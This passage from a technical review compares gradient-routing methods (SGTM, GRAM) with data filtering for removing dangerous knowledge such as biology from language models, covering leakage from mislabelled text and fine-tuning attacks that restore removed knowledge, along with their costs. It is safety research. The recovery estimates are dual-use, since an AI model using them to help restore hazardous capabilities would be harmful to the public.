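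The model is only an illustration, and one of its assumptions favors gradient routing. It assumes that $r$ and $f$ learn equally fast, so $r$ would stop at 0.5 even with no flagged text. In SGTM's bilingual model, however, the removable parameters make up less than 2% of the network. If the shared side learned ten times as fast as $f$ from each missed example, alternating flagged and missed examples in small steps would leave about 0.83 of the fact in $r$.

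A real network also has an opposing effect that a single number can't represent. The gradient for the weights leading out of a hidden unit is proportional to the unit's activation. Flagged Spanish text trains some removable units to respond strongly to Spanish, so missed Spanish text then changes those units' outgoing weights more than those of units that barely respond, which specialises the responsive units further. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it, and Shilov and colleagues call the process self-reinforcing.

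### Where missed Spanish sends its gradients

Shilov and colleagues tested for this specialisation in their model of English and Spanish stories. They took an SGTM model that had trained with perfect labels and gave it test stories in both languages as if none had a label, with every parameter active and no gradient masked. For each story $x$ they measured the relative gradient norm,

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

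separately for the removable and the shared parameters. This is roughly the proportion by which the story would change each group.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the shared ones, while English stories produced larger relative gradients in the shared parameters. The removable parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. So far, these results match what absorption predicts.

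The shared parameters fit the prediction less well. English stories changed them only slightly more than Spanish stories did, and the two distributions largely overlap. Yet the ablated model doesn't know much Spanish. Its forget loss hardly fell when 20% of the Spanish had no label, although changes of nearly equal size should have taught it a good deal. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain this discrepancy, but suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

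This could happen in at least two ways. Updates from different Spanish stories might point in different directions and mostly cancel out. Or they might train the shared parameters to do things that help only while the removable ones are present, such as passing information to the Spanish units. The second possibility is less reassuring because ablation would make that knowledge useless without erasing it, and later training might make it useful again.

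The measure also makes the separation look cleaner than it is. It divides the norm of each group's gradient by the norm of its parameters, which is reasonable when one group is so much smaller. But the shared parameters outnumber the removable ones by about 50 to 1, so if typical weights are about the same size in both groups, equal relative gradients mean the shared parameters' gradient is about seven times as large in absolute terms.

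The model in this test had also never trained on Spanish text that the labels missed. The measurement shows where updates from such text would go once the removable parameters have specialised. It does not cover early training, when absorption should be weakest.

### Measuring the leak in tokens

Gradient norms show where a model is changing, but a developer needs to know how much of the subject survives ablation. Shilov and colleagues measure this as leakage. They train a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gives a curve of Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. They then take the loss of an ablated SGTM model and find the number of openly trained tokens that would have produced it, interpolating between the two nearest models. Leakage is

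$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need for the same loss}}{\text{Spanish tokens the classifier missed}}.$$

In the main example, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. The ablated model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of these two token counts, $0.965/144$, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed.

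The 965,000 tokens are about 0.13% of all the Spanish in the corpus, so by this measure SGTM with a classifier that caught 80% of the Spanish did as well as a filter that caught about 99.87%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% at miss rates of up to 40%. If the classifier missed 40% of the Spanish, or 287 million tokens, and leakage was 2%, the missed text would be equivalent to about 5.7 million openly trained tokens.

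These numbers are impressive, but they are based on raw loss, so true leakage could be higher than measured. Shilov and colleagues left out their correction for very low token probabilities to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. The first Spanish tokens that an ordinary model sees mostly teach it which Spanish tokens are common. An ablated model that has lost this shallow knowledge can therefore look as if it has seen very little Spanish, even if some grammar remains in the shared parameters.

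The estimate of leakage from missed text can also be too high, because it includes whatever the ablated model learned from flagged Spanish through the embeddings, which both languages could update.

### Leakage falls as models grow

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models of four sizes. At every miss rate, larger models leaked a smaller share of the missed text. They see this as a sign that SGTM will localise knowledge better in still larger models.

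Every model had one attention head and 64 hidden units reserved per layer, so the reserved share of each layer shrank as the models grew. The number of removable parameters still increased, because each unit in a larger model has more connections and the larger models have more layers. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published dimensions.

| Model size (parameters) | 8 million | 18 million | 34 million | 64 million |
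|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Hidden units per layer | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Reserved hidden units per layer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Removable parameters | 0.11 million | 0.25 million | 0.54 million | 1.18 million |
| Training steps | 3,989 | 9,204 | 17,484 | 33,120 |

The number of removable parameters grew more than tenfold, and training became about eight times as long. Either change alone could reduce leakage, because more removable parameters can hold more Spanish, and a longer run gives them more flagged text to specialise on before most of the missed text arrives. The trend holds within this range, but it doesn't show that size alone is the cause, or that a developer could keep the removable part the same size while the rest of the model grows.

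The leakage ratio can also fall while the equivalent number of leaked tokens rises. At the same miss rate, the largest model trained on about eight times as much missed Spanish as the smallest, so its equivalent number of leaked tokens would be lower only if its leakage ratio were less than about an eighth of the smallest model's.

### Routing a few words affects their neighbours

If flagged text creates features that are useful more widely, routing a few words should also capture related words that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, described earlier, tests this. The researchers routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. The training data were about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus half of a collection of hazardous biology papers.

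They deleted the reserved units, repaired the general damage with a little web text, then trained the model on two of the hazardous papers for 20 steps and recorded the lowest loss. The table shows how far each loss remained above its value before the deletion.

| Test text | Remaining increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 0.171 |
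| Ordinary web text | 0.032 |

An increase of 0.171 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%, compared with about 3% for web text. Leaving out the routed words hardly changes the result, so the method did more than make the model bad at predicting "virus". The original units also didn't learn to suppress those words, a concern in the tree experiment, because the routing weight here was nearly zero rather than strongly negative.

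The gap between biology and web text is less convincing. The repair on web text used 4,096 passages, while the repair on biology used only two papers, shown repeatedly. A model could recover more slowly on biology just because it had less to learn from. A commenter on the forum post about routing and filtering concluded from this result that routing with partial labels still resists retraining much less than filtering does.

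Cloud and colleagues also routed a single token, "California", in a model with 303 million parameters. In 13 of the model's 20 layers, they let that token's gradient reach only one number in the list of values that the layers pass along. After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector aligned with that number. "California" ranked first, and "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were in the top ten. When they added a constant to that number while the model generated text, four of five samples mentioned California, compared with none of the five ordinary samples.

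That is a striking degree of control but weak evidence for absorption. Language models tend to represent the names of American states similarly, so a direction that aligns with "California" would probably be close to "Oregon" even without absorption. The experiment also didn't test whether the model had stopped learning about California in the rest of its parameters, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters for removal.

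### Does a network need to store a fact twice?

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that once a model can get a dangerous fact from the removable parameters, encoding it again elsewhere does not improve the model's predictions, so training does not push the shared parameters to learn it. A filtered model has no removable parameters, so if the fact helps to predict documents that the filter missed, the model has to learn it in parameters that it will keep.

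The two-parameter model supports a weaker version of this claim. Once $f$ has learned the fact, training no longer pushes $r$ to learn it, but until then both learn it at the same time, and nothing afterwards removes what $r$ has learned.

One commenter on the post doubted that the knowledge would stay in the removable parameters. The removable parameters in a late layer depend on the outputs of earlier layers, and backpropagation through them also sends a learning signal to those earlier layers. The commenter expected this signal to distil the dangerous knowledge into the earlier layers, and gave a probability of about 63% that the ablated network would retain noticeably more of it than one trained on filtered data (at least 0.2 in log-probability).

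SGTM's masks already block this signal for flagged text, in both early and late layers. The objection still applies to missed text, because none of it is masked. The best evidence against it is the forum post's result on the tree stories, where the difference was about 0.2 in favour of routing with half the labels missing. The commenter later added that they had misread the post and that the experiments they were asking for already existed.

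Those experiments show that the leak through earlier layers is small enough for routing to beat a filter with the same labels, but the leak may not be zero. Some of the weakly separated gradients in SGTM's shared parameters could be this signal.

The same commenter suggested fixing this by blocking the gradient just behind the removable parameters, so that none flows from them to earlier layers. None of the variants Shilov and colleagues compared does this. It would probably have a drawback, because removable units in early layers would also lose the gradient that reaches them through removable units in later layers. Similar gradient distortions were one of the problems with the older activation masks.

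The other main objection, which came up with the Spanish stories, is that the removable parameters may have too little capacity. If $f$ can't go above 0.5 in the two-parameter model, flagged examples stop helping once $f$ reaches that limit, and missed examples raise $r$ to 0.5 however good the classifier is. Cloud and colleagues advise checking whether the chosen region can learn what the developer routes to it.

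Reserving more space may not solve the problem, because the half-labelled GRAM experiment worked well only with much smaller modules. A developer has to find a size that is neither too small nor too large, probably by testing on small models.

### Labels that the model can see

The forum post also recommends that people who publish dangerous material tag it with fixed marker strings, one for each category, so that developers can route it reliably. This could weaken absorption, because if every flagged document contains a marker, the removable parameters may come to respond to the marker instead of the subject. Those parameters would then not activate on missed documents, which have no marker, and the shared parameters would learn the material instead. Removing the markers before training would avoid this problem.

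Another commenter raised a more speculative version of this worry, that a model that could detect from the markers which parameters its gradients would update might use this information to influence what the rest of the network learns.

Cloud and colleagues have some evidence on visible labels from a simple game in which an agent on a five-by-five grid can walk to a diamond or a ghost. The agent could see which squares were supervised. Its network had one module for diamonds, one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a supervised square, only the matching module learned from the episode, and the gate learned to select that module. Unsupervised episodes updated the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond module. With each square supervised 5% of the time, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much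 supervision.

So specialisation can survive even when the network can see the labels, but in this experiment it depended on the gate. When Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate so that both modules always contributed equally, the modules specialised early in training, but on average the effect then faded. This weakens the case for the self-reinforcing account, because the fixed gate is the closer match to SGTM, where the removable parameters are always active on unlabelled text. A game learned by trial and error differs from language modelling in many ways, and the bilingual model showed no such fading, but we can't assume that specialisation maintains itself.

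### Evidence from GRAM

Some of the better evidence for absorption comes from GRAM models trained with complete labels. In the 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues let flagged text update the shared parameters half the time, and they sampled that text three or four times as often as usual. The shared parameters therefore received one and a half to two updates, on average, from each flagged document. After ablation, the model still did no better on the removed subjects than a filtered model never trained on them, and both had a compute ratio of 0.49.

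In the half-label experiment, by contrast, a filtered model that trained on half of the same kind of text had a ratio of 0.85. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different model sizes and averaged over slightly different subjects. Still, the gap is large, and a major difference is whether a specialised module was active while the shared parameters trained on the text.

The two-parameter model predicts a less clean result. A flagged example that updates both parameters has the same effect as a missed one, so updating $r$ on every second flagged example is equivalent to the alternating case, and about a third of the fact should stay in $r$. Real networks evidently separate knowledge better than that, perhaps because their hidden units can specialise.

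Roland and colleagues credit absorption for GRAM's advantage when half the labels are missing, but they call this a hypothesis in their setting and list as a limitation that they don't know whether direct investigation would support it. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on the same missed text, one with the modules active on that text and one with them switched off. If absorption is the cause, most of the advantage over filtering should disappear in the model trained with the modules off.

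## Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

A real classifier tends to miss the documents that are hardest for it to recognise, whereas deleting labels at random leaves missed text that looks just like the flagged text. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM with a real classifier's errors by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens) and trying to remove its knowledge of biology. All the label errors came from the classification service that Wikipedia uses to sort its articles by topic.

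### One topic per article

The service scores each article on 64 topics, and Shilov and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring one as the article's label. The articles labeled biology, which contained 3.7% of all tokens, were the forget data.

This rule causes misses because many articles belong to several topics. Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper (2021), in *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia*, counted an average of 2.5 topics per article in the tags that Wikipedia's volunteer editors apply. The highest score doesn't necessarily go to the most important topic. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Machine learning models/Production/Language agnostic link-based article topic*, which describes a classifier of this kind, a score measures confidence that a topic is relevant, and biography and geography generally score higher than vaguer topics. In one sample output, the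 article on the painter Frida Kahlo scores 0.86 for biography and 0.48 for visual arts, so the one-topic rule would count it only as biography. An article about a biologist's discoveries could easily be left out of the forget data in the same way.

Nobody measured how much biology the labels missed, but Johnson and colleagues' classifier allows a rough estimate. It found 93.8% of the articles that editors had tagged as biology. If Shilov and colleagues' labels caught the same share, and the missed articles were of typical length, about 9 million tokens from biology articles would have stayed in the retain data.

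The true figure is probably higher. Johnson and colleagues counted every topic that scored above 0.5, not just the top one, and the Wikimedia Foundation cautions that gaps in the editors' tags make recall look better than it is. The estimate also leaves out passages of biology in articles that are mainly about something else. Shilov and colleagues took their labels from Wikipedia's ORES service, whose topic model uses an article's text, while the estimate comes from Johnson and colleagues' classifier, which uses only the article's links. The two classifiers found similar shares of the editors' tags on English articles (81.7% and 80.8% across all topics), but their recall on biology may differ.

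### Two filters and one masked model

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on three adjacent topics likely to contain some biology: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

SGTM reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each of the 16 layers, about 4.2 million parameters or 1.7% of the model. The biology articles went into the flagged stream. A random 10% of the other articles went into the harmless stream, and the rest were unlabelled.

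This test is harder than the Spanish one in one respect. About a tenth of the missed biology should have ended up in the harmless stream, where SGTM protects no better than a filter does. In the Spanish test, the harmless stream contained no Spanish.

The researchers then measured loss on held-out articles about biology, the three adjacent topics, and general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society). None of these groups includes physics, mathematics or computing, so the results don't show how much the methods hurt performance in those subjects. As in the Spanish experiment, the researchers applied the correction for extremely improbable tokens to every model before measuring loss.

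### Compute penalties

The table gives compute penalties relative to an ordinary model trained on all the data. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in these runs, so each penalty can be converted to the size of an ordinary model with the same loss. The figures in parentheses are estimates of that size, in millions of parameters.

| | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
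| Biology | 95% (57) | 96% (51) | 99% (25) |
| Adjacent subjects | 7% (245) | 67% (146) | 38% (200) |
| General knowledge | −10% (266) | −15% (272) | 5% (248) |

All three methods removed most of the model's biology knowledge by this measure. The SGTM model, at 99%, predicts biology about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, while the weak filter's model, at 95%, matches one trained with 5%. That is a fivefold difference, although rounding means it could be anywhere from 3 to 11.

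The SGTM figure is also the least certain of the three. The smallest model on the reference curve has 34 million parameters and used about 1.8% of the largest model's compute, so SGTM's 1% result depends on extrapolating below the measured range. The filters' results of 4% and 5% are within that range.

The strict filter removed three more topics than the weak filter, but this lowered the biology figure only from 5% to 4% of the compute, while the penalty on those topics rose from 7% to 67%. This suggests that articles on these adjacent topics weren't the main source of any biology knowledge left in the weak filter's model. Much of the remaining biology score may reflect general language skill, which no filter would remove.

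Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that penalties this high might make filtering look practical. They argue that frontier models learn more from each example and so could pick up a capability from the few documents a filter misses. The experiment doesn't test that argument, because its filters worked well.

### Why filtering improved general knowledge

Both filtered models did better on general subjects than the ordinary model. Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more non-biology text.

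The published batch size and number of steps imply about 5.1 billion tokens of training on a corpus of 3.7 billion, so the ordinary model went through the corpus about 1.4 times. The filtered models replaced the removed text by repeating the remaining articles slightly more often. A developer who could replace it with unused text might gain more, and one who simply ended training early would gain less or nothing.

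The weak filter's gain seems larger than the extra training on other text can explain. Removing 3.7% of the text lets the model train on about 4% more of everything else, yet its general score improved as much as it would with 10% more compute. The filtered model may also have benefited from not storing biology. But modest variation between runs could account for part of the gain, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute on these curves. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, a 10% increase in compute lowers loss by only about 1%.

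SGTM's loss of about 5% on general knowledge (Shilov and colleagues also give it as 6%) is equally small in raw terms. They describe it as the extra compute used by the masking operations, but it measures how much less the model learned from the same training compute rather than how much training slowed down. Some loss is expected because the shared parameters learn nothing from the biology articles, which also contain much ordinary English.

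### The cost to medicine and chemistry

SGTM hurt performance on the adjacent subjects much more than the weak filter did (a 38% penalty, compared with 7%). Some penalty is unsurprising even with the weak filter, because knowing biology helps a model predict medical text.

Absorption is a likely reason for the rest. Most medical articles went into the unlabelled stream, where the removable parameters were active. Parameters that had learned about cells and proteins from flagged articles would also have helped to predict legitimate medical text on those subjects, and would have learned from it. Ablation would then have deleted that medical knowledge along with the biology. So the process that removes unlabelled biology can also remove knowledge the developer wants to keep.

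Some of the 38% may reflect successful removal, however. The adjacent test articles were selected using the same one-topic labels, so some are partly or even mainly about biology. A model with no knowledge of biology should do worse on those. To separate the two effects, people would have to mark which passages in a sample of medical articles are about biology.

Some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Anthropic raises this as a deeper open problem for both filtering and methods like GRAM.

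Shilov and colleagues present the 38% as an advantage because it is well below the strict filter's 67% and comes with more thorough removal of biology. That is a fair argument against the strict filter, but that filter is a crude way to act on uncertain labels. It discards medical articles that contain no biology and keeps biographies of biologists. The classification service scores every article for biology, so a developer could instead remove any article that scores above some low threshold, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with their classifier. Such a filter, which Shilov and colleagues didn't test, might remove more biology than the weak filter without losing most of medicine.

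### Equal compute or equal loss

The table compares finished models trained with the same amount of compute. In this comparison, SGTM is best at removing biology, but the weak filter is better than SGTM at keeping everything else.

Shilov and colleagues put more weight on comparing the forget loss of models matched on retain loss. The weak filter's model roughly matched the finished SGTM model's general loss at step 8,500 of 9,689, and the strict filter's model did so at step 8,000. Both filtered models were worse at biology at those steps than at the end of training, but SGTM's biology loss was still higher, so undertraining alone doesn't explain its lead.

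SGTM also had the highest biology loss when the models were matched on adjacent subjects. The strict filter did better than the weak one when the models were matched on general knowledge, but worse when they were matched on adjacent subjects, whose articles the strict filter had removed.

Comparing SGTM and filtering at equal retain loss is the right way to test whether SGTM separates biology from other knowledge more cleanly. For a developer choosing between the two methods, however, this comparison favours SGTM because it leaves out the extra compute SGTM needs to reach the same retain loss. Comparing finished models favours filtering because it fully accounts for that extra compute.

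On general knowledge, the SGTM model performs as well as an ordinary model trained with 0.95 times the compute, and the weak filter's model performs as well as one trained with 1.10 times. These figures imply that SGTM would need roughly 16% more compute to match the weak filter. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, where the figures are 0.62 and 0.93, it would need roughly 50% more.

If the percentages stayed the same in a larger run, that 50% would raise the SGTM model's biology from 1% to 1.5% of the original compute, still well below the weak filter's 5%. A developer would pay 50% more for training to reduce the remaining biology by about two thirds. That could be worthwhile for a narrow and very dangerous subject, but it would be hard to justify for biology as a whole.

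### Whether the model really lost its biology

A high average loss can be misleading if a few tokens cause most of it, so Shilov and colleagues looked at how losses were distributed across individual tokens in the biology test articles. SGTM moderately raised the loss on many tokens and didn't produce a long tail of extreme losses. This is the pattern one would expect if the model had lost knowledge across biology.

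This check is useful but limited. The researchers ran it after applying the correction that makes extremely improbable tokens more likely, which may have already removed some extreme losses. The distribution also doesn't separate biological terms from ordinary words, so a model with generally worse English could show a similar shift, although the small penalty on general knowledge is evidence against that explanation. GRAM's token-by-token examples address the question more directly, because they show that removing the virology module mainly affected words such as "viral".

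The choice of test articles is a bigger problem. The classifier that labelled the training text also selected the biology test set, so the test measures knowledge of the kind of biology that the classifier recognises, which is the kind a filter removes most completely. A model could have learned a good deal about biology from accounts of epidemics or the lives of naturalists without doing much better on this test.

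This probably makes all three methods look more effective than they are, and it isn't clear which method's results are inflated most. Filtering might look much worse when tested on biology that the labels missed, because the filtered model trained on that text like any other. But the missed text might also be too unlike the flagged articles to activate SGTM's removable parameters, in which case SGTM would leak more too. Testing on biology passages that human readers picked from articles with other labels would show which of these happened.

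The biology experiment also lacks an equivalent of the Spanish experiment's perfect filter, which showed how high the forget loss should be for a model that had never seen Spanish. Without that reference, some of SGTM's lead over the filters could come from damage to the model's ability to use general knowledge on biology text. Shilov and colleagues also retrained the models on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned, which tests for superficial removal better than any of these measurements.

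Shilov and colleagues did not test what the models could do with their remaining biology knowledge. They say their models are too small to give meaningful results on benchmarks of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. They also acknowledge that the forget data, at nearly 4% of the corpus, is probably a larger share than hazardous text would be.

### Other ways of masking

Shilov and colleagues ran the biology experiment with four other forms of gradient routing, all using the same reserved heads and hidden units. None of the four beat the weak filter.

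| Method | Effect of flagged text on the shared parameters | Compared with filtering at equal retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | No updates | Better than both filters |
| Activation-gradient masking | No updates to most of the masked units' weights, but down-projections and unmasked layers still learn | Similar to the weak filter |
| Activation masking | Units switched off during prediction, but down-projections still learn | Similar to the weak filter |
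| SGTM with shared projections | MLP and attention output projections learn | Worse than both filters |
| SGTM with shared attention | All attention heads and the MLP down-projections learn | Worse than both filters |

Activation masking is a stronger intervention than the older activation-gradient masking because it switches off the shared units while the model predicts flagged text. Those predictions then depend much more on the removable parameters. Activation masking used compute inefficiently, but activation-gradient masking was even less efficient.

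The two looser versions of SGTM finished with better general and adjacent knowledge than standard SGTM, but they let more biology into the shared parameters. The version with shared attention closely resembles an earlier method called Memorization Sinks.

With this classifier's natural errors, routing flagged text towards reserved parameters beat a simple filter only when that text could change almost no other parameters. This is less encouraging than the result from the tree stories, where the older method beat filtering whenever labels were missing. However, the tree stories were much simpler text, and larger removable parts might have helped the alternatives here.

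### The model before ablation

Strict masking also left the full model poor at biology before ablation, with the 85% penalty mentioned earlier. Looser masks and more reserved units reduced that penalty to 30%.

Before ablation, the looser model also had a penalty of only 3% on adjacent subjects and was about 1% better than the ordinary model on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues had changed the harmless stream at the same time, putting 25% of the general articles in it while keeping the adjacent articles at 10%. They also tried an intermediate version with 128 hidden units and shared down-projections, but did not test enough combinations to show how much each change contributed.

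After ablation, the looser model had an 88% compute penalty on biology, which Shilov and colleagues call only modestly below the 95% they got from filtering. But this means the model performs as well on biology as an ordinary model trained on 12% of the compute, compared with 5% for filtering and 1% for standard SGTM. These correspond to ordinary models of about 88, 57 and 25 million parameters, respectively.

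The looser model is therefore worse than a weak filter at keeping biology out of the public version, but one training run produces both versions. GRAM, which Roland and colleagues designed to produce both in one run, later performed much closer to an ordinary model on the subjects it kept.

### Military history instead of biology

To check whether the result was specific to biology, Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with "military and warfare" as the forget data and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent topics. SGTM again had a higher forget loss than either filter at every level of retain loss, and again finished with a higher retain loss.

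The repeat is useful partly because the military labels are probably much less reliable than the biology labels. Johnson and colleagues' classifier caught 61.6% of the articles that editors had tagged as military, compared with 93.8% for biology, and 19% of the articles it flagged as military lacked the tag. If Shilov and colleagues' labels had similar errors, SGTM kept its advantage even though the classifier missed more than a third of the military articles.

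Absorption should then have given SGTM a larger lead on military topics than on biology, because the filtered model would have had more missed text to learn from. Shilov and colleagues plot the military losses but don't convert them into compute penalties, and raw loss differences can't be compared fairly between subjects with different reference curves.

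## Attempts to retrain the removed knowledge

A high forget loss shows that a model predicts forget text badly, but its parameters may still hold most of the knowledge. Unlearning often leaves models in this state. The unlearning method that researchers most often compare with filtering and masking is RMU, the scrambling technique that REX uses for cleanup. When Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to their ordinary Wikipedia model, it changed only the MLPs in 3 of the 16 layers, leaving the biology knowledge in the other parameters intact.

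A higher loss on the removed text does not always mean that a model is harder to retrain. *DETER*, which trains models against medical text during pretraining, compared two versions of a 224-million-parameter model. In one, ordinary training and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages, while in the other, each had its own. The medical loss was 25.2 above an unfiltered model's with shared averages and 8.1 above it with separate averages. But the model with shared averages needed only 2.5 times as much medical text as a filtered model to regain the unfiltered model's loss, while the model with separate averages needed 3.4 times as much.

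To test for hidden knowledge, researchers fine-tune the finished model on forget text and track how fast its forget loss falls. Hidden knowledge should return after very little text. A model without the knowledge has to learn it, but will do so faster than an untrained network because it already knows the language and neighbouring subjects. The best baseline is therefore a model trained on well-filtered data, which shows how fast the loss falls when the knowledge was never there.

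### Regaining biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of their Wikipedia models on an even mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the biology tokens each model needed to match the biology loss of the model trained on everything. The last column of the table compares that count with the roughly 137 million tokens of labelled biology in the corpus.

| | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens | Share of the corpus's biology |
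|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

SGTM and both filters passed the retraining test, which RMU failed. To regain the lost biology, the SGTM model needed a large part of the text from which the ordinary model had learned it, so SGTM had not merely hidden the knowledge.

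Masking resisted retraining no better than filtering did. SGTM took as many steps to retrain as the strict filter and 8% more than the weak filter. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the 8% difference may be a single measurement interval. SGTM started with a clearly higher biology loss than either filter, but almost none of that difference remained at the end. Its loss stayed above the strict filter's for the first 150 steps, or about 39 million tokens, which would matter against someone with little text to retrain on.

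SGTM's model was also slightly worse at general subjects, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weak filter's, then followed the same path, and the two regained the baseline loss in about the same number of steps. SGTM stayed ahead of the strict filter for only the first 100 steps or so. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM had removed some of the biology superficially and most of it deeply. That seems right, and it means that part of SGTM's higher forget loss in the Wikipedia experiment came from superficial removal.

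The test could not have shown much benefit from absorption. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the weak filter missed about 9 million tokens from biology articles. If training on those tokens reduced the fine-tuning its model needed by about the same amount, a model trained with a perfect filter would have needed about 94 million tokens instead of 85 million. The test could have shown a much larger difference if the classifier had missed half of the biology text.

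### When the attacker has little text

Roland and colleagues modelled a more limited attacker, who had ample computing time but only 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject. They trained the models on these passages for up to 200 rounds and kept the best result. For the 800-million-parameter models, the sample was about 1.3% of what the ordinary model had seen on each subject.

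With complete labels, GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did. The comparison with unlearning is clearest in the children's stories, where the attacker fine-tuned on 128 passages per topic. This raised the compute ratio on removed topics by 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model towards random guesses on the text to be forgotten, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is nearly full recovery.

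Larger models resisted retraining better, whether Roland and colleagues had used GRAM or filtering. Some of this trend comes from the design of the test, because the attacker's sample stayed the same size while the training corpus grew. The sample was about 22% of the original text on each subject for the 50-million-parameter model and 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. An attacker who could gather more text for a larger model would do better than the one in this test.

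### Retraining after a known share of labels is missing

Two experiments address whether a masked model stays hard to retrain when its classifier has missed much of the text it should have flagged, but neither used SGTM. The Wikipedia and fully labelled GRAM tests don't show this.

Cloud and colleagues trained their tree-story models with different shares of the forget stories labelled. They then fine-tuned each model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest forget loss it reached. Whenever some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate kept more of its increase in forget loss than filtering did. Filtering was the hardest to undo when every story was labelled. In that case, RMU had the highest forget loss before retraining but lost most of its increase afterwards.

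Cloud and colleagues also corrected for Expand-Route-Ablate's generally weaker model by comparing its loss with its own loss before ablation. With this correction, however, it did no better than RMU at full labelling. The correction doesn't remove the damage that ablation itself causes, which was considerable in those models. Combining the two methods gave better resistance than either alone, so each probably removed some knowledge that the other didn't.

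The second experiment is the half-labelled GRAM test described earlier. Before any fine-tuning, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, and the half-labelled filter's was 0.85. According to the research web page, a small amount of fine-tuning removed most, but not all, of GRAM's lead over the filter. Nobody appears to have measured how much text would erase the lead completely, or to have retrained SGTM models at a known miss rate. The Spanish models would suit such a test well because a perfectly filtered model already exists for comparison.

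### What retraining costs

A method can be much harder to undo than unlearning and still be cheap to undo. Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as RMU, a gap similar to the one on Wikipedia. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, far longer than earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one such run costs about $50, assuming the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

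Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned their own protein models on the viral sequences they had filtered out, and measured how much computation it took to match an unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. The table lists these amounts in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
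| 3 billion | 14–24 |

Retraining the 3-billion-parameter model takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and costs $47 to $79. Pretraining it took roughly 300 times as much computation. At 650 million parameters, retraining closed a loss gap of about 0.4 on viral proteins and raised loss on non-viral proteins slightly, by at most 0.026.

The amount of retraining needed to recover the removed knowledge rises steeply with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large models. The trend is less clear when retraining is measured as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with model size, while Rathi and Radford had found that it shrank. One difference between the studies is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

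Retraining on the 92 million biology tokens that undid SGTM would cost about a dollar at the same price per operation, because the Wikipedia model is so small. A well-equipped attacker's main obstacle is probably collecting the right text. Filtering and masking do little more than delay the attacker if that text is public. If it is scarce, the tests with half a million tokens probably represent the real threat better.

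### Training against the forget text

*DETER* tries to make relearning slower than it would be for a model that had never seen the text. It first removes the documents that a classifier ranks as most medical, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of those documents, which changes the parameters to make their text less likely. It neither reserves nor deletes parameters, so the released model has the same structure as an ordinary one.

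The table shows how many millions of tokens of text from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
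| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning the removed knowledge took about twenty times as much training after suppression as after document filtering. Suppression left general loss 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, while filtering alone left it 0.02 below. Suppression harmed performance on biology questions more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did.

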